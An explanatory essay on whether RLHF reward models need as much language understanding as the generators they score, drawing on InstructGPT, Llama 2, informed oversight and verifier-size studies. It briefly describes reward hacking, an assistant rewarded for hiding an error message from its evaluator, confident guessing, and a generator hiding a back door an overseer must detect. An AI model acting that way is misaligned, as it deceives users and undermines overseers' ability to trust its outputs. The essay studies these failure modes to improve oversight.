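# Whether a reward model must understand text as well as the generator it scores

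## The claim and where it comes from

A reward model is a neural network that scores text written by a language model, the generator, and developers use the scores to train the generator. People compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator learns to write responses that score well. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. (Papers often call the generator the policy while it is in training.) During this training, human judgment reaches the generator only through the score, so a fault that the reward model cannot detect goes uncorrected.

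How well a reward model must understand language to score text is an open question. In 2022, Lambert, Castricato, von Werra and colleagues suggested that a reward model needs about as much capacity to understand text as the generator needs to write it. They made this suggestion, called the parity claim here, in *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a tutorial on the blog of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They offered no experiment to support it.

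### How a reward model works

Nearly every reward model starts as a language model, which takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A language model learns to do this in pretraining, on a very large body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge of language and the world at that stage. To make a reward model, engineers replace the last layer, which produces the next-token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs a single number. The other layers start with the weights they already had. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the prompt and response go through the network together and the new layer converts the network's internal state at the last token into the score. A reward model therefore inherits its understanding from an existing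 language model, which developers have to choose.

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt. Absolute scores from different people are noisy, because one person's 7 is another's 5, so developers ask only which response is better. They connect these choices to scores with a formula that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

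$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and the training loss for a pair is $-\ln P(\text{chosen} > \text{rejected})$.

Suppose the prompt asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. Response A gives 100 °C, response B gives 90 °C, and the labeler picks A. If the reward model scores A at 1.8 and B at 0.6, the difference is 1.2, the formula gives A a 77% chance of being preferred, and the loss is about 0.26. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 23% and the loss rises to 1.46. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which raises A's score relative to B's, and the push is more than three times as strong in the second case. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.8 and 100.6 would give the same loss as 1.8 and 0.6. It also doesn't depend on why A is better, so a reward model that simply favoured larger numbers would do as well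 on this pair as one that understood the physics.

The usual test of a finished reward model is static accuracy, the share of fresh pairs on which it gives the human choice the higher score. This share can look low. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports 72.4% for labelers whose judgments were in the training data and 69.6% for other labelers. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward model may still have had some room to improve, even though its 72.4% accuracy was close to that agreement rate. With that rate of agreement, a model that always predicted the majority choice would score about 73% if the disagreements were concentrated in pairs that split labelers evenly, and about 84% if they were spread evenly over all pairs.

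Some scorers keep the ordinary output layer and give a verdict in words, such as "A" or "Yes". A language model used this way is called a judge, and it serves as a reward model when developers train on its verdicts.

The simplest use of the scores is best-of-N, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator produces N responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In an example from Lambert, four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-4 returns the first.

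The other use of a reward model is to train the generator. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, the generator writes a response and the reward model scores it. An update then makes the response's tokens more probable if it scored higher than expected, and less probable if it scored lower. The expected score comes from another network, the value function, which predicts the final score of an unfinished response. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 rounds of this for each generator.

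Left alone, the process can go wrong in a particular way. The generator may drift into gibberish that happens to score well, which is an extreme case of reward hacking: raising the score without raising the quality. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the generator in training, $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy it started from, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$'s probabilities have moved from $\pi_0$'s. In practice, developers estimate it from the sampled text. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, a response whose log-probability has risen by 10 since the start loses 0.2 points of reward. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with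 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

Best-of-N sampling and training the generator probably require different things of a reward model, and one that understands text well enough for the first may not understand it well enough for the second. Best-of-N with a small N only requires the reward model to rank a handful of ordinary responses. Training steers the generator, over thousands of updates, towards whatever the reward model overrates, including kinds of text absent from the reward model's training pairs.

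### The sentence and the sizes beside it

The Hugging Face tutorial presents the parity claim as "an intuition" that preference models (another name for reward models) "need to have similar capacity to understand the text" they score as a model would need to write it. The claim follows a remark that the successful RLHF systems so far had used reward models of varying size relative to their generators. OpenAI used a generator with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a reward model with 6 billion, Anthropic used 10 to 52 billion for both, and DeepMind used 70 billion for both.

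If capacity is measured by size, the first pair on the list contradicts the sentence after the list, because OpenAI's reward model was 29 times smaller than the generator. It would be unfair to make too much of this, since Lambert and colleagues were explaining a young technique to newcomers and stress in the same tutorial that nobody had explored its design choices thoroughly. The papers the list draws on show why developers picked the sizes they did.

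Ouyang and colleagues trained generators of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters and used one 6B reward model for all of them, so the scorer was larger than the generator in one case, equal in another and far smaller in the third. They had also tried 175B reward models, which could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, meaning that they could predict the labelers' choices somewhat better. They decided against the larger models for two reasons unrelated to how much a scorer needs to understand. The 175B models were less stable to train, which made them a poor starting point for the value function (InstructGPT's value function began as a copy of the reward model). Running a 175B reward model and a 175B value function alongside the generator would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed.

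In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models "led to equally strong PPO models". Taken at face value, this means that a better predictor of human choices did not produce a better generator, which is some evidence against the parity claim. The evidence is thin, because the passage gives no figures for the comparison. The tasks were also not very demanding by later standards. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and the largest categories were free generation, open question answering and brainstorming. A 6B model may be able to tell a good product description from a bad one and still be unable to judge a long proof.

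The Anthropic entry appears to contain an error. Earlier, the same tutorial gives the range as 10 million to 52 billion parameters, which is close to the range Bai and colleagues report. They trained generators of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the last. They did this in two sets of runs. One set used a 52B reward model for every generator, and the other used a reward model the same size as the generator. Because the reward model was never smaller than the generator, the runs can test whether a larger reward model helps but not whether a smaller one would be good enough.

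DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue agent that Glaese and colleagues describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), fits the claim best, and here too there was a practical motive. They fine-tuned two reward models, one for human preferences and one for breaches of Sparrow's rules, from Chinchilla 70B, the language model on which the generator was also built. They froze the bottom 64 of its 80 layers and trained only the top 16, so the generator and both reward models could share one copy of the frozen layers. A reward model as large as the generator therefore needed little extra memory, while a smaller one from another family would have had no layers to share. Sparrow is also an unusually literal case of parity, since the generator and reward models have four fifths of their layers in common.

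The tutorial's reading list includes a second counterexample, also from DeepMind. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that answers questions and backs each answer with a quotation from a web page. The generator had 280B parameters, while the reward model started from a 7B model of the same family, 40 times smaller. Human raters still judged the answers clearly better when the system used the reward model, whether for best-of-N or for training, than when it relied on supervised fine-tuning alone. It probably helped that the reward model had much less to read than the generator. The generator worked from long documents, whereas the reward model received only the question, the answer and the quoted passage, because that was all the human raters saw.

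Small reward models remained common after 2022. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the reward model as usually much smaller than the language model. Lambert later used a 70B reward model with a 13B generator and reported in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* (2024) that it raised some benchmark scores, but not reliably.

### What "capacity to understand" could mean

So far, size has served as a proxy for capacity, as in the tutorial's list. But the phrase could mean at least four things, and the parity claim is more plausible for some than for others.

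Of the ways to define understanding, parameter count is the easiest to measure and the furthest from the ordinary sense of the word. Two models of equal size can differ greatly in understanding if one has trained on more or better text.

A second meaning of "understanding" is knowledge from pretraining. A test case in Bai and colleagues shows how this differs from reading skill. A user asks how American presidential elections work. One response admits ignorance, and the other gives a fluent account with wrong numbers, listing 270 electors in total and 250 needed to win, when the correct numbers are 538 and 270. Anthropic's reward models scored the fluent account far higher. The account is easy to follow, but catching the error requires knowing the correct numbers. The text was also unusual for these models, because people wrote it, while the training pairs came from language models. Concern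 about knowledge later led Meta to start the reward models for Llama 2 from checkpoints, or saved versions, of the chat model itself.

Reading comprehension, the ability to work out what a given text states and implies, is closest to the tutorial's wording. Researchers have rarely isolated it in a reward model, though Ouyang and colleagues came close by accident. Their final reward model started from a 6B GPT-3 further trained on nine public language datasets, several of which (including CoQA, DROP, QuAC and RACE) consist of passages with questions about them. They kept this starting point mostly for historical reasons and found similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The extra practice at reading tests therefore made no visible difference to the reward model. This is only weak evidence against comprehension as the bottleneck, since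 such practice can teach a model the format of the answers without making it a better reader.

The last meaning is the ability to do the task that the reward model grades, such as solving an equation, fixing a bug or writing a summary. This ability requires more than comprehension, since a person can follow every line of a chess commentary and still play badly.

Within a family of models, the larger ones usually know more, read better and solve more problems. Replacing a small reward model with a large one therefore changes size, knowledge, comprehension and problem-solving ability together, which makes it impossible to tell which change mattered. Most experiments vary parameter count, as *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) did with reward models of 32B and 200B, or compare models by their ability to do the task. Both approaches are convenient because developers release models in a range of sizes and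 benchmarks supply problems with known answers. There is much less evidence about knowledge or comprehension alone, and most of it is indirect.

There are roughly three views on the parity claim. Those who think parity is needed argue that a reward model cannot reward a difference it cannot detect, so the generator will outgrow any scorer that understands less than it does. Others think a reward model can understand less than the generator because judging is easier than writing. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu et al., 2024) argues that a model learns to compare two responses more easily than to produce a good one. A third view is that the fit between the two models matters more than how much either understands. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that a generator can learn arbitrarily slowly from even a perfectly accurate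 reward model if that model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the generator tends to write.

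## The case that a reward model must know what the generator knows

The best arguments for the parity claim are about knowledge and have little to do with size. A reward model can mark down a false statement only if its weights or input contain information showing it is false. If the generator has information relevant to a response's quality that the reward model lacks, training can make responses worse while their scores rise.

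### Differences the reward model cannot detect

Suppose two short biographies of a minor composer are identical except that one gives the right year of death and the other is ten years off. A reward model with no information about the composer gives them nearly the same score. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference near zero means each biography has about a 50% chance of being preferred, so training does not push the generator towards the right year.

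That alone does little harm, because training does not push the generator towards the wrong year either. Harm occurs when accuracy conflicts with something the reward model does detect. Suppose labelers usually preferred biographies with exact dates, since writers who know a subject tend to be precise, and the reward model learned to add half a point for an exact date. A generator that knows only the year can now gain half a point by inventing a day and a month. It doesn't need to plan this, because some samples will include an invented date by chance, and PPO makes such text more probable because those samples score higher.

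Lang and Emmons (2024) formalize the problem for human evaluators. If evaluators see everything that happened, and pick the better of two outcomes more reliably the further apart the outcomes are, their choices contain enough information to recover the true objective. This is no longer guaranteed when they see only part of what happened. In one example, an AI assistant runs into an error in two attempts to install software from the command line, and suppresses the error message in one of them. The evaluator sees a clean log and prefers that attempt, so training on the preference rewards hiding errors. Even an evaluator who understands software very well may choose wrongly, because the log doesn't show the error.

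How often this happens in ordinary RLHF is an empirical question. The generator has to write responses that differ in ways the reward model cannot detect, which is close to certain for factual text. Anthropic's reward models, for example, preferred the fluent account of presidential elections with the wrong numbers. The features the reward model does detect must also lead the generator away from quality, which is less certain because precise, confident text is often better. The argument also requires only that the reward model detect differences among the responses the generator is likely to write, which may take far less knowledge than the generator has.

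### Mismatched knowledge and invented answers

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which Meta trained on 1.4 million of its own human comparisons together with public data. Meta started both from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would "know" what the chat model knows. Otherwise, according to the paper, a reward model and the chat model could have an information mismatch, which might favour hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.

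They do not explain how a mismatch would do this. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had described a mechanism three months earlier in a talk at Berkeley, although he was mainly concerned with training by imitation. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained network as containing something like a graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to turn into answers. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "sci-fi". The network already has that fact, so it learns to report what it knows. Now suppose the data also include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer, *Solo*, is missing from the network's graph. Although the answer is correct, the network learns to produce a film title without knowing one, and the habit carries over to other questions.

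The people who write the examples cannot avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that imitation distorts a model's confidence whenever the demonstrator's knowledge differs from the model's own. A demonstrator who knows less than the model will cause the opposite error, teaching it to hedge about things it could have answered.

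Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, and *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) supports this. Small models fine-tuned on a larger model's answers gave more wrong answers to new questions than those fine-tuned on a small model's answers. The experiment involved no reward model, so it supports the general mechanism but does not test Meta's application of it. Llama 2's training included a mismatch of the kind Schulman described. Touvron and colleagues sampled and selected responses only with the 70B chat model, then fine-tuned the smaller chat models on the results. They left the effects for future work.

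Schulman's remedy was reinforcement learning on the generator's own answers. Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument but limits it to questions the model must answer from memory. He thinks imitation works well when the facts are in the prompt, as in summarization. Invented answers are usually wrong, so with reinforcement learning they score badly over time, and the generator learns to answer when it has the fact and to abstain when it doesn't. A generator that never writes "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so Goldberg suggests first teaching the phrase by imitation, then giving high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for errors.

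One of two objections readers raised under Goldberg's essay was that fine-tuning all the weights can add the missing fact to the network, so that it learns something true. Goldberg already gives a partial answer in the essay. He argues that memorizing one question-answer pair is harmless, but developers want the training to generalize, and training on a question the model couldn't answer teaches it a general habit of answering anyway.

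The other objection was that InstructGPT's results seemed to show the reverse, with more hallucination after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Another reader replied that this was true only of the 175B generator, and by a small margin. That was also the only generator larger than the 6B reward model, so the pattern is what a mismatch between the two would produce. But this is weak evidence, because the margin was small and the measure covered tasks such as summarization, where the labelers could compare the response with the text in the prompt. Catching those errors takes careful reading more than stored knowledge.

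### Rewarding a guess

Reinforcement learning solves Schulman's problem only if the scores depend on whether the answers are true. Suppose a generator's best guess at a factual question is right 60% of the time. A right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer −2, and an admission of ignorance 0. On average, guessing is worth

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-2) = -0.2$$

so the generator should say that it doesn't know. More generally, a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth $3p - 2$, which is positive only when $p$ is above two thirds.

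Now let four different reward models score the guess, each giving 0 to "I don't know".

| Reward model | Average score if right | Average score if wrong | Average score for guessing | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 1 | −2 | −0.2 | Admitting ignorance |
| Unsure, but correctly puts the guess at 60% | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Admitting ignorance |
| Catches half of the wrong answers and accepts the rest | 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | Guessing |
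| Cannot check the answer and gives every confident one 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Guessing |

With the last of these, the generator earns half a point for guessing, which leaves the user 0.2 worse off, and training will make it guess more. Partial knowledge in the reward model may not be enough to prevent this. If the reward model catches a share $d$ of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, guessing scores $1 - 1.2d$ on average, so the reward model has to catch more than five sixths of the errors before admitting ignorance scores better.

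The strongest argument for parity comes from the case where the reward model is unsure of the answer. It cannot tell a right guess from a wrong one, but it still gives the generator the correct incentive because it has the same information, so its score reflects the same uncertainty. A reward model with less information might have only the generator's average accuracy on such questions, say 80%. It would then score any answer at $3 \times 0.8 - 2 = 0.4$ and reward guessing even on the hard questions, although its estimate is right on average and it has no bias towards confident prose.

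Knowledge is not sufficient, however, because the incentive also depends on how heavily the reward model penalizes wrong answers. Schulman complained that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which answer is better without a good signal of how much better. Suppose labelers prefer a right answer to an admission of ignorance 95% of the time, and prefer the admission to a wrong answer 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these choices puts right answers 2.94 points above the admission and wrong answers 2.94 points below it. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.59 points above the admission on average. This reward model identifies every right answer and still encourages guessing, because the labels record how consistently people prefer one answer to another, not how much worse a wrong answer is.

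Llama 2's reward models used the strength of labelers' preferences as a partial remedy. Labelers also marked whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The training loss subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference between the two scores, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences, which pushed the scores of very different responses further apart. The margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on clearly separable pairs, but Touvron and colleagues did not measure whether it reduced guessing.

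The same problem arises even when the scorer's knowledge is perfect, as when a program checks each answer against a known solution. If right answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes research in which Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argue that post-training does roughly this, and that it should penalize errors more than "I don't know". According to Isha Puri, a doctoral student quoted in MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (2026), models become both more capable and more overconfident under the usual training. Puri's team had better results with a method called RLCR, which also rewards a model for stating its confidence accurately. Some of the fabrication that developers might blame on a reward model's lack of knowledge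 therefore comes from how they set the rewards.

### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, has made the most demanding version of the knowledge argument. He argues that whoever assigns the reward must be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good its proposed action is, a requirement he calls informed oversight. One of his examples is an agent that is rewarded for original art. If the agent copies an obscure painting, even an overseer with excellent taste will give it a high reward unless the overseer can find out what the agent copied.

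Arbital's *Informed oversight* puts this more formally. An agent $A$ produces an output $y$, the overseer $B$ returns the reward $B(y)$, and the overseer wants outputs for which the true value $U(y)$ is high. The incentive is right if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to $A$, which roughly means that the agent cannot predict the overseer's errors. In symbols, for every output $y$,

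$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average expected by someone with the agent's information. The output that the agent expects to score best is then also the output it expects to be best.

In the guessing example, a guess is worth −0.2 on average, given the generator's information. The reward model that gives every confident answer 0.5 therefore overrates guesses by a predictable 0.7, and training can exploit the gap. The reward model that knows the answer meets the condition, and so does the one that is as uncertain as the generator. Either may be wrong about a particular guess, but the direction of the error can't be predicted from the generator's information.

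This requires more than equal knowledge, because a reward model can know as much as the generator overall and still lack the one fact that matters. Producing a response can also give the generator knowledge it didn't have before. Suppose a generator hides a back door in a long program, and the reward model is an exact copy of the generator from before it began writing. The generator knows where the back door is because it chose the location, but the copy has to find it, even though it started with the same facts and skills. Arbital accordingly describes oversight as difficult even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

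In another respect, informed oversight requires less than parity, because the overseer needs only the knowledge that bears on the agent's choice. An overseer of translations doesn't need to know chemistry unless the agent translates a chemistry paper. Parameter count is a poor guide to whether an overseer meets this requirement. A small program that searches a complete catalogue of paintings would catch a copied picture that a vast network might miss if it had never seen the original.

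Christiano's own proposals give the overseer an advantage over the agent, with more computing time and, ideally, some access to the agent's internal workings. He has tried to define when an overseer is well enough informed by imagining an outsider who hears what the overseer and the agent each believe about some quantity. The overseer knows enough if the outsider would always accept its estimate, whatever the agent's estimate was. No reward model in ordinary use is guaranteed to meet this standard.

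The argument applies to today's language models only to the extent that a generator's knowledge affects the responses it tries. Christiano imagines an agent that uses everything it knows to get a high reward. PPO reinforces only text that the generator samples, so a generator that could copy an obscure painting or hide a back door will never be rewarded for it if it never does it. More capable generators that reason at length about how to score well would be closer to Christiano's agent.

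### What a shared checkpoint provides

Meta started the reward model and the generator from the same weights, so at the outset they had the same facts. For this to reduce hallucination, the reward model must still have those facts after its own training, its score must depend on them, and the generator must not learn much that the reward model lacks. These are empirical premises that Touvron and colleagues did not test. They also report no comparison with a reward model of equal size from another family, which would have shown whether the shared starting point reduced hallucination.

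Most of the knowledge probably survives reward-model training. Touvron and colleagues used a low learning rate and trained their reward models for only one pass over the data, because longer training led to overfitting. Some loss is still possible. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on new facts does damage partly by degrading knowledge the model already had. A reward model may lose less, because it learns to output a score and doesn't have to reproduce new facts, but this is a guess.

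The labels determine how much a reward model's score depends on the truth. Suppose that when two answers differ only in accuracy, labelers choose the accurate one 55% of the time, because they can't always check. When two answers differ only in confidence, they choose the confident one 75% of the time. A reward model that fits both patterns by adding the two effects gives 0.20 points for accuracy and 1.10 for confidence. A confident falsehood then scores 0.90 points higher than a hesitant truth, which gives it a 71% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model may have the correct fact in its weights and still score the falsehood higher, because the labels it was trained on favored confidence more strongly than accuracy.

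The numbers are invented but the concern about labelers is common. Schulman noted in the Berkeley talk that they often lack the information to verify a statement, so RLHF ends up rewarding what sounds right. Eric Mitchell, in a doctoral dissertation at Stanford, writes that annotators often prefer the more eloquent response to the more factual one, which produces models "optimized for rhetoric rather than truth". In the abstract of a later lecture, Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describes the whole method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the goal and the result. A shared checkpoint does nothing for the link between the truth and the labelers. (Whether trained reward models do use what they know is a question that researchers can test directly.)

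Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that prompting alone did not give well-calibrated estimates of whether an answer was correct. Fine-tuning on a small set of answers graded as right or wrong did much better. This suggests that a network can contain usable information about correctness but need explicit training to report it. The trained models could also estimate the uncertainty of other models, which weakens the case for building the reward model and generator from the same checkpoint. A reward model from a different family might therefore know enough, though shared lineage could still matter for other reasons.

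The accuracy figures for Llama 2 provide similar evidence. On Meta's own helpfulness test, Meta's helpfulness model picked the human choice 63.2% of the time. GPT-4, a generally stronger model with no training for the task, did so 58.6% of the time, and two public reward models built on much smaller networks scored about 53%. General ability seems to have helped GPT-4 beat the public reward models, but it did not make up for Meta's training on comparisons of the same kind as the test. These results do not separate the effects of size, knowledge and training data, or distinguish factual errors from other reasons for preferring a response.

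The generator also keeps changing, and in the tutorial that proposed the parity claim, Hugging Face called the joint evolution of the two models an open research question. Ordinary RLHF probably teaches the generator few new facts, since a single score per response carries very little information. In Schulman's picture, RLHF mostly changes how the generator uses the facts it has. Touvron and colleagues were more concerned that the generator's style and range of responses would shift. Reward model accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar kinds of text, so they collected new comparisons every week, using responses from the latest chat models. These comparisons make the new text familiar to the reward model, but they can add only knowledge that the labelers had.

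The generator can also lose abilities during training. The third version of Llama 2's chat model, fine-tuned only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhymes, and Meta added back good samples from earlier versions to fix this. The generator is most likely to come to know more than the reward model when it has a source of information besides the score. If it can search the web or run code and the reward model sees only the final response, then from the start of training the generator has information the reward model lacks, even if the two began with identical weights.

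## The case that judging takes less understanding than writing

A response can give a reward model information it lacked. Someone stuck on a crossword clue often sees at once that a suggested answer fits, because recognizing the answer takes less understanding than finding it. If the same is true of text in general, a reward model can understand less than the generator and still steer it. How much less depends heavily on the task.

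### Short checks and long ones

The clearest cases are puzzles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines of a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. With 20 points there are about 60 quadrillion possible routes, and nobody knows a method that finds a valid one quickly in every large network. Checking a proposed route takes 20 look-ups, one for each line it uses, plus a check that no point repeats.

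Language models can also judge answers that they cannot write. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, on pairs of routes of which only one was a Hamiltonian cycle. An ordinary reward model picked the right route in 98.0% of new pairs. A second kind, which derives its score from the probability that the language model gives to the response, did so in 99.3%. This second kind can also generate text, but none of the routes it generated was valid.

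In mathematics, checking a solution can be easier than finding one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes solving a problem as finding a chain of deductions from the premises to the conclusion, and checking as confirming that a given chain holds. Checking stays easy only if a verifier can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) assume this and prove that a learned verifier can then make a weak generator much more reliable by rejecting bad steps until the generator produces a good one.

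Suppose a generator gets each step of a ten-step proof right 20% of the time. Alone, it completes the proof about once in ten million attempts. With a perfect verifier checking each step, it needs about five tries per step, or 50 in all. But if the verifier accepts 5% of the wrong steps, an accepted step is right only 83% of the time, and the finished proof has a 16% chance of being correct. Long proofs therefore need a very strict verifier. Balcan and colleagues cite an earlier result that learning a verifier that never accepts faulty reasoning can take a number of examples proportional to the number of candidate verifiers, far more than learning one that is usually right.

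Essays and facts fit the argument less well. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes both from computational problems. Many readers can recognize great prose without being able to write it, but no short procedure settles whether an essay is good, so it is hard to measure how well a model judges essays. A bare fact, such as a composer's year of death, has no steps to check. Recognizing the date may still be easier than recalling it, much as people can pick a name from a list when they couldn't recall it unprompted.

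### Why a reward model may be easier to learn

The argument also has a statistical version, about how much data each model needs. Developers can train a generator directly on human preferences with DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes the chosen response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. RLHF first trains a reward model on the same pairs. This extra step cannot add information about what people prefer, yet it usually produces a better generator. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that both methods lead to the same generator under idealized conditions, then investigate why they don't in practice.

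The explanation they favour is that the reward function is often simpler than the generator that maximizes it. To score a path through a maze, a model needs to check only that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To produce one, it has to know which way to turn at every junction. For text, let $r(y)$ be the reward for a finished response $y$. If a generator maximizes reward plus a bonus for variety, then after the text $s$ it chooses the next token $a$ with probability proportional to

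$$\sum_{y \text{ starting with } sa} e^{r(y)}$$

The sum covers every way the response could continue, whereas the reward model scores only the one response it receives.

Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Learning a fairly simple reward function from preferences first therefore narrows the search, because reinforcement learning then has to consider only generators that do well under such a function. DPO has to search all generators, including many that fit the training pairs without following any simple standard of quality.

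Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarization with Pythia models. They compared DPO on a fixed set of human preferences with online DPO, in which the generator writes 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the best and worst form a new training pair. Both used the same algorithm, starting checkpoint and human data. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. This gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data.

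The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should vanish when scoring is no simpler than writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, which left almost nothing to plan, and online DPO gained about one point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words from a human-written reference summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. To score summaries accurately by this measure, a reward model would in effect have to memorize the reference for every prompt, and a model that had done so could write it out. Online DPO gained nothing in this experiment.

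These results support the statistical argument, but they are also compatible with the parity claim. The reward model and generator started from the same checkpoint, so they began with the same understanding of text. The experiments suggest that a network that already understands text needs less preference data to learn to judge than to learn to write, but they don't show that a network with less understanding would judge as well.

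A further experiment tested this more directly by varying the size of the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model much smaller than the generator did almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no discernible improvement. This is some of the best evidence that a reward model doesn't need as many parameters as the generator. But the case was an easy one, because the source text is in the prompt, so the reward model needs little outside knowledge, and best-of-N does not train the generator to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Noisy preference labels may also have limited all the reward models to similar performance, whatever their size.

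Razin and colleagues question another part of the evidence. Swamy and colleagues had found that reward models derived from a generator's own probabilities are less accurate than those with a separate scoring layer, and attributed this to the extra difficulty of learning to generate. But the model that scored 99.3% on Hamiltonian cycles was derived from a generator's probabilities, and it could not generate a cycle. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can separate right from wrong responses while raising the total probability of right ones by no more than a constant factor, so a tiny probability can stay tiny. They attribute the lower accuracy instead to a heavier reliance on the particular words in a response. Their objection does not affect the tests with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L, or the experiment on size.

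### Parameters in the generator or the verifier

The idea that a small verifier is enough goes back at least to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model as the generator, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a verifier to predict whether each solution's final answer was right. On test problems, they sampled 100 solutions and kept the one the verifier scored highest, which improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

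Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" and did not check the solutions thoroughly.

The comparison changes both models at once, so it does not show that verifier size hardly matters. Suppose a large generator is right 40% of the time and a small one 20%. A small verifier accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, while a large verifier accepts 90% and 25%. If the system samples until the verifier accepts a solution, the accuracies are as follows.

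| | Large generator | Small generator |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 40% | 20% |
| Small verifier | 57% | 33% |
| Large verifier | 71% | 47% |

The large generator with the small verifier beats the reverse pairing by ten points, because far more of the large generator's solutions are correct. But replacing the small verifier with the large one adds about 14 points with either generator. The 2021 result therefore shows the value of a large generator but does not show how much a larger verifier would add to it.

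Another experiment by Cobbe and colleagues suggests that understanding does matter. They trained some verifiers to predict both the text of solutions and their correctness, and these did better than verifiers of the same size trained on correctness alone. They reasoned that a better grasp of the language should help a verifier tell solutions apart, though the extra task may also have reduced overfitting.

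In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about size on the same benchmark. They trained generators and verifiers of three sizes and had the verifier choose among 48 solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved, with the score for a single attempt in the first row.

| | 125M generator | 350M generator | 1.3B generator |
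|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 63.1 | 65.9 | 68.2 |
| 125M verifier | 68.9 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| 350M verifier | 67.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| 1.3B verifier | 76.1 | 79.2 | 81.5 |

The smallest generator with the largest verifier solved 76.1% of the problems, while the largest generator with the smallest verifier solved 71.7%. Liu and colleagues concluded that parameters may be more useful in the verifier than in the generator, and said this contradicted their intuition that verifying is easier.

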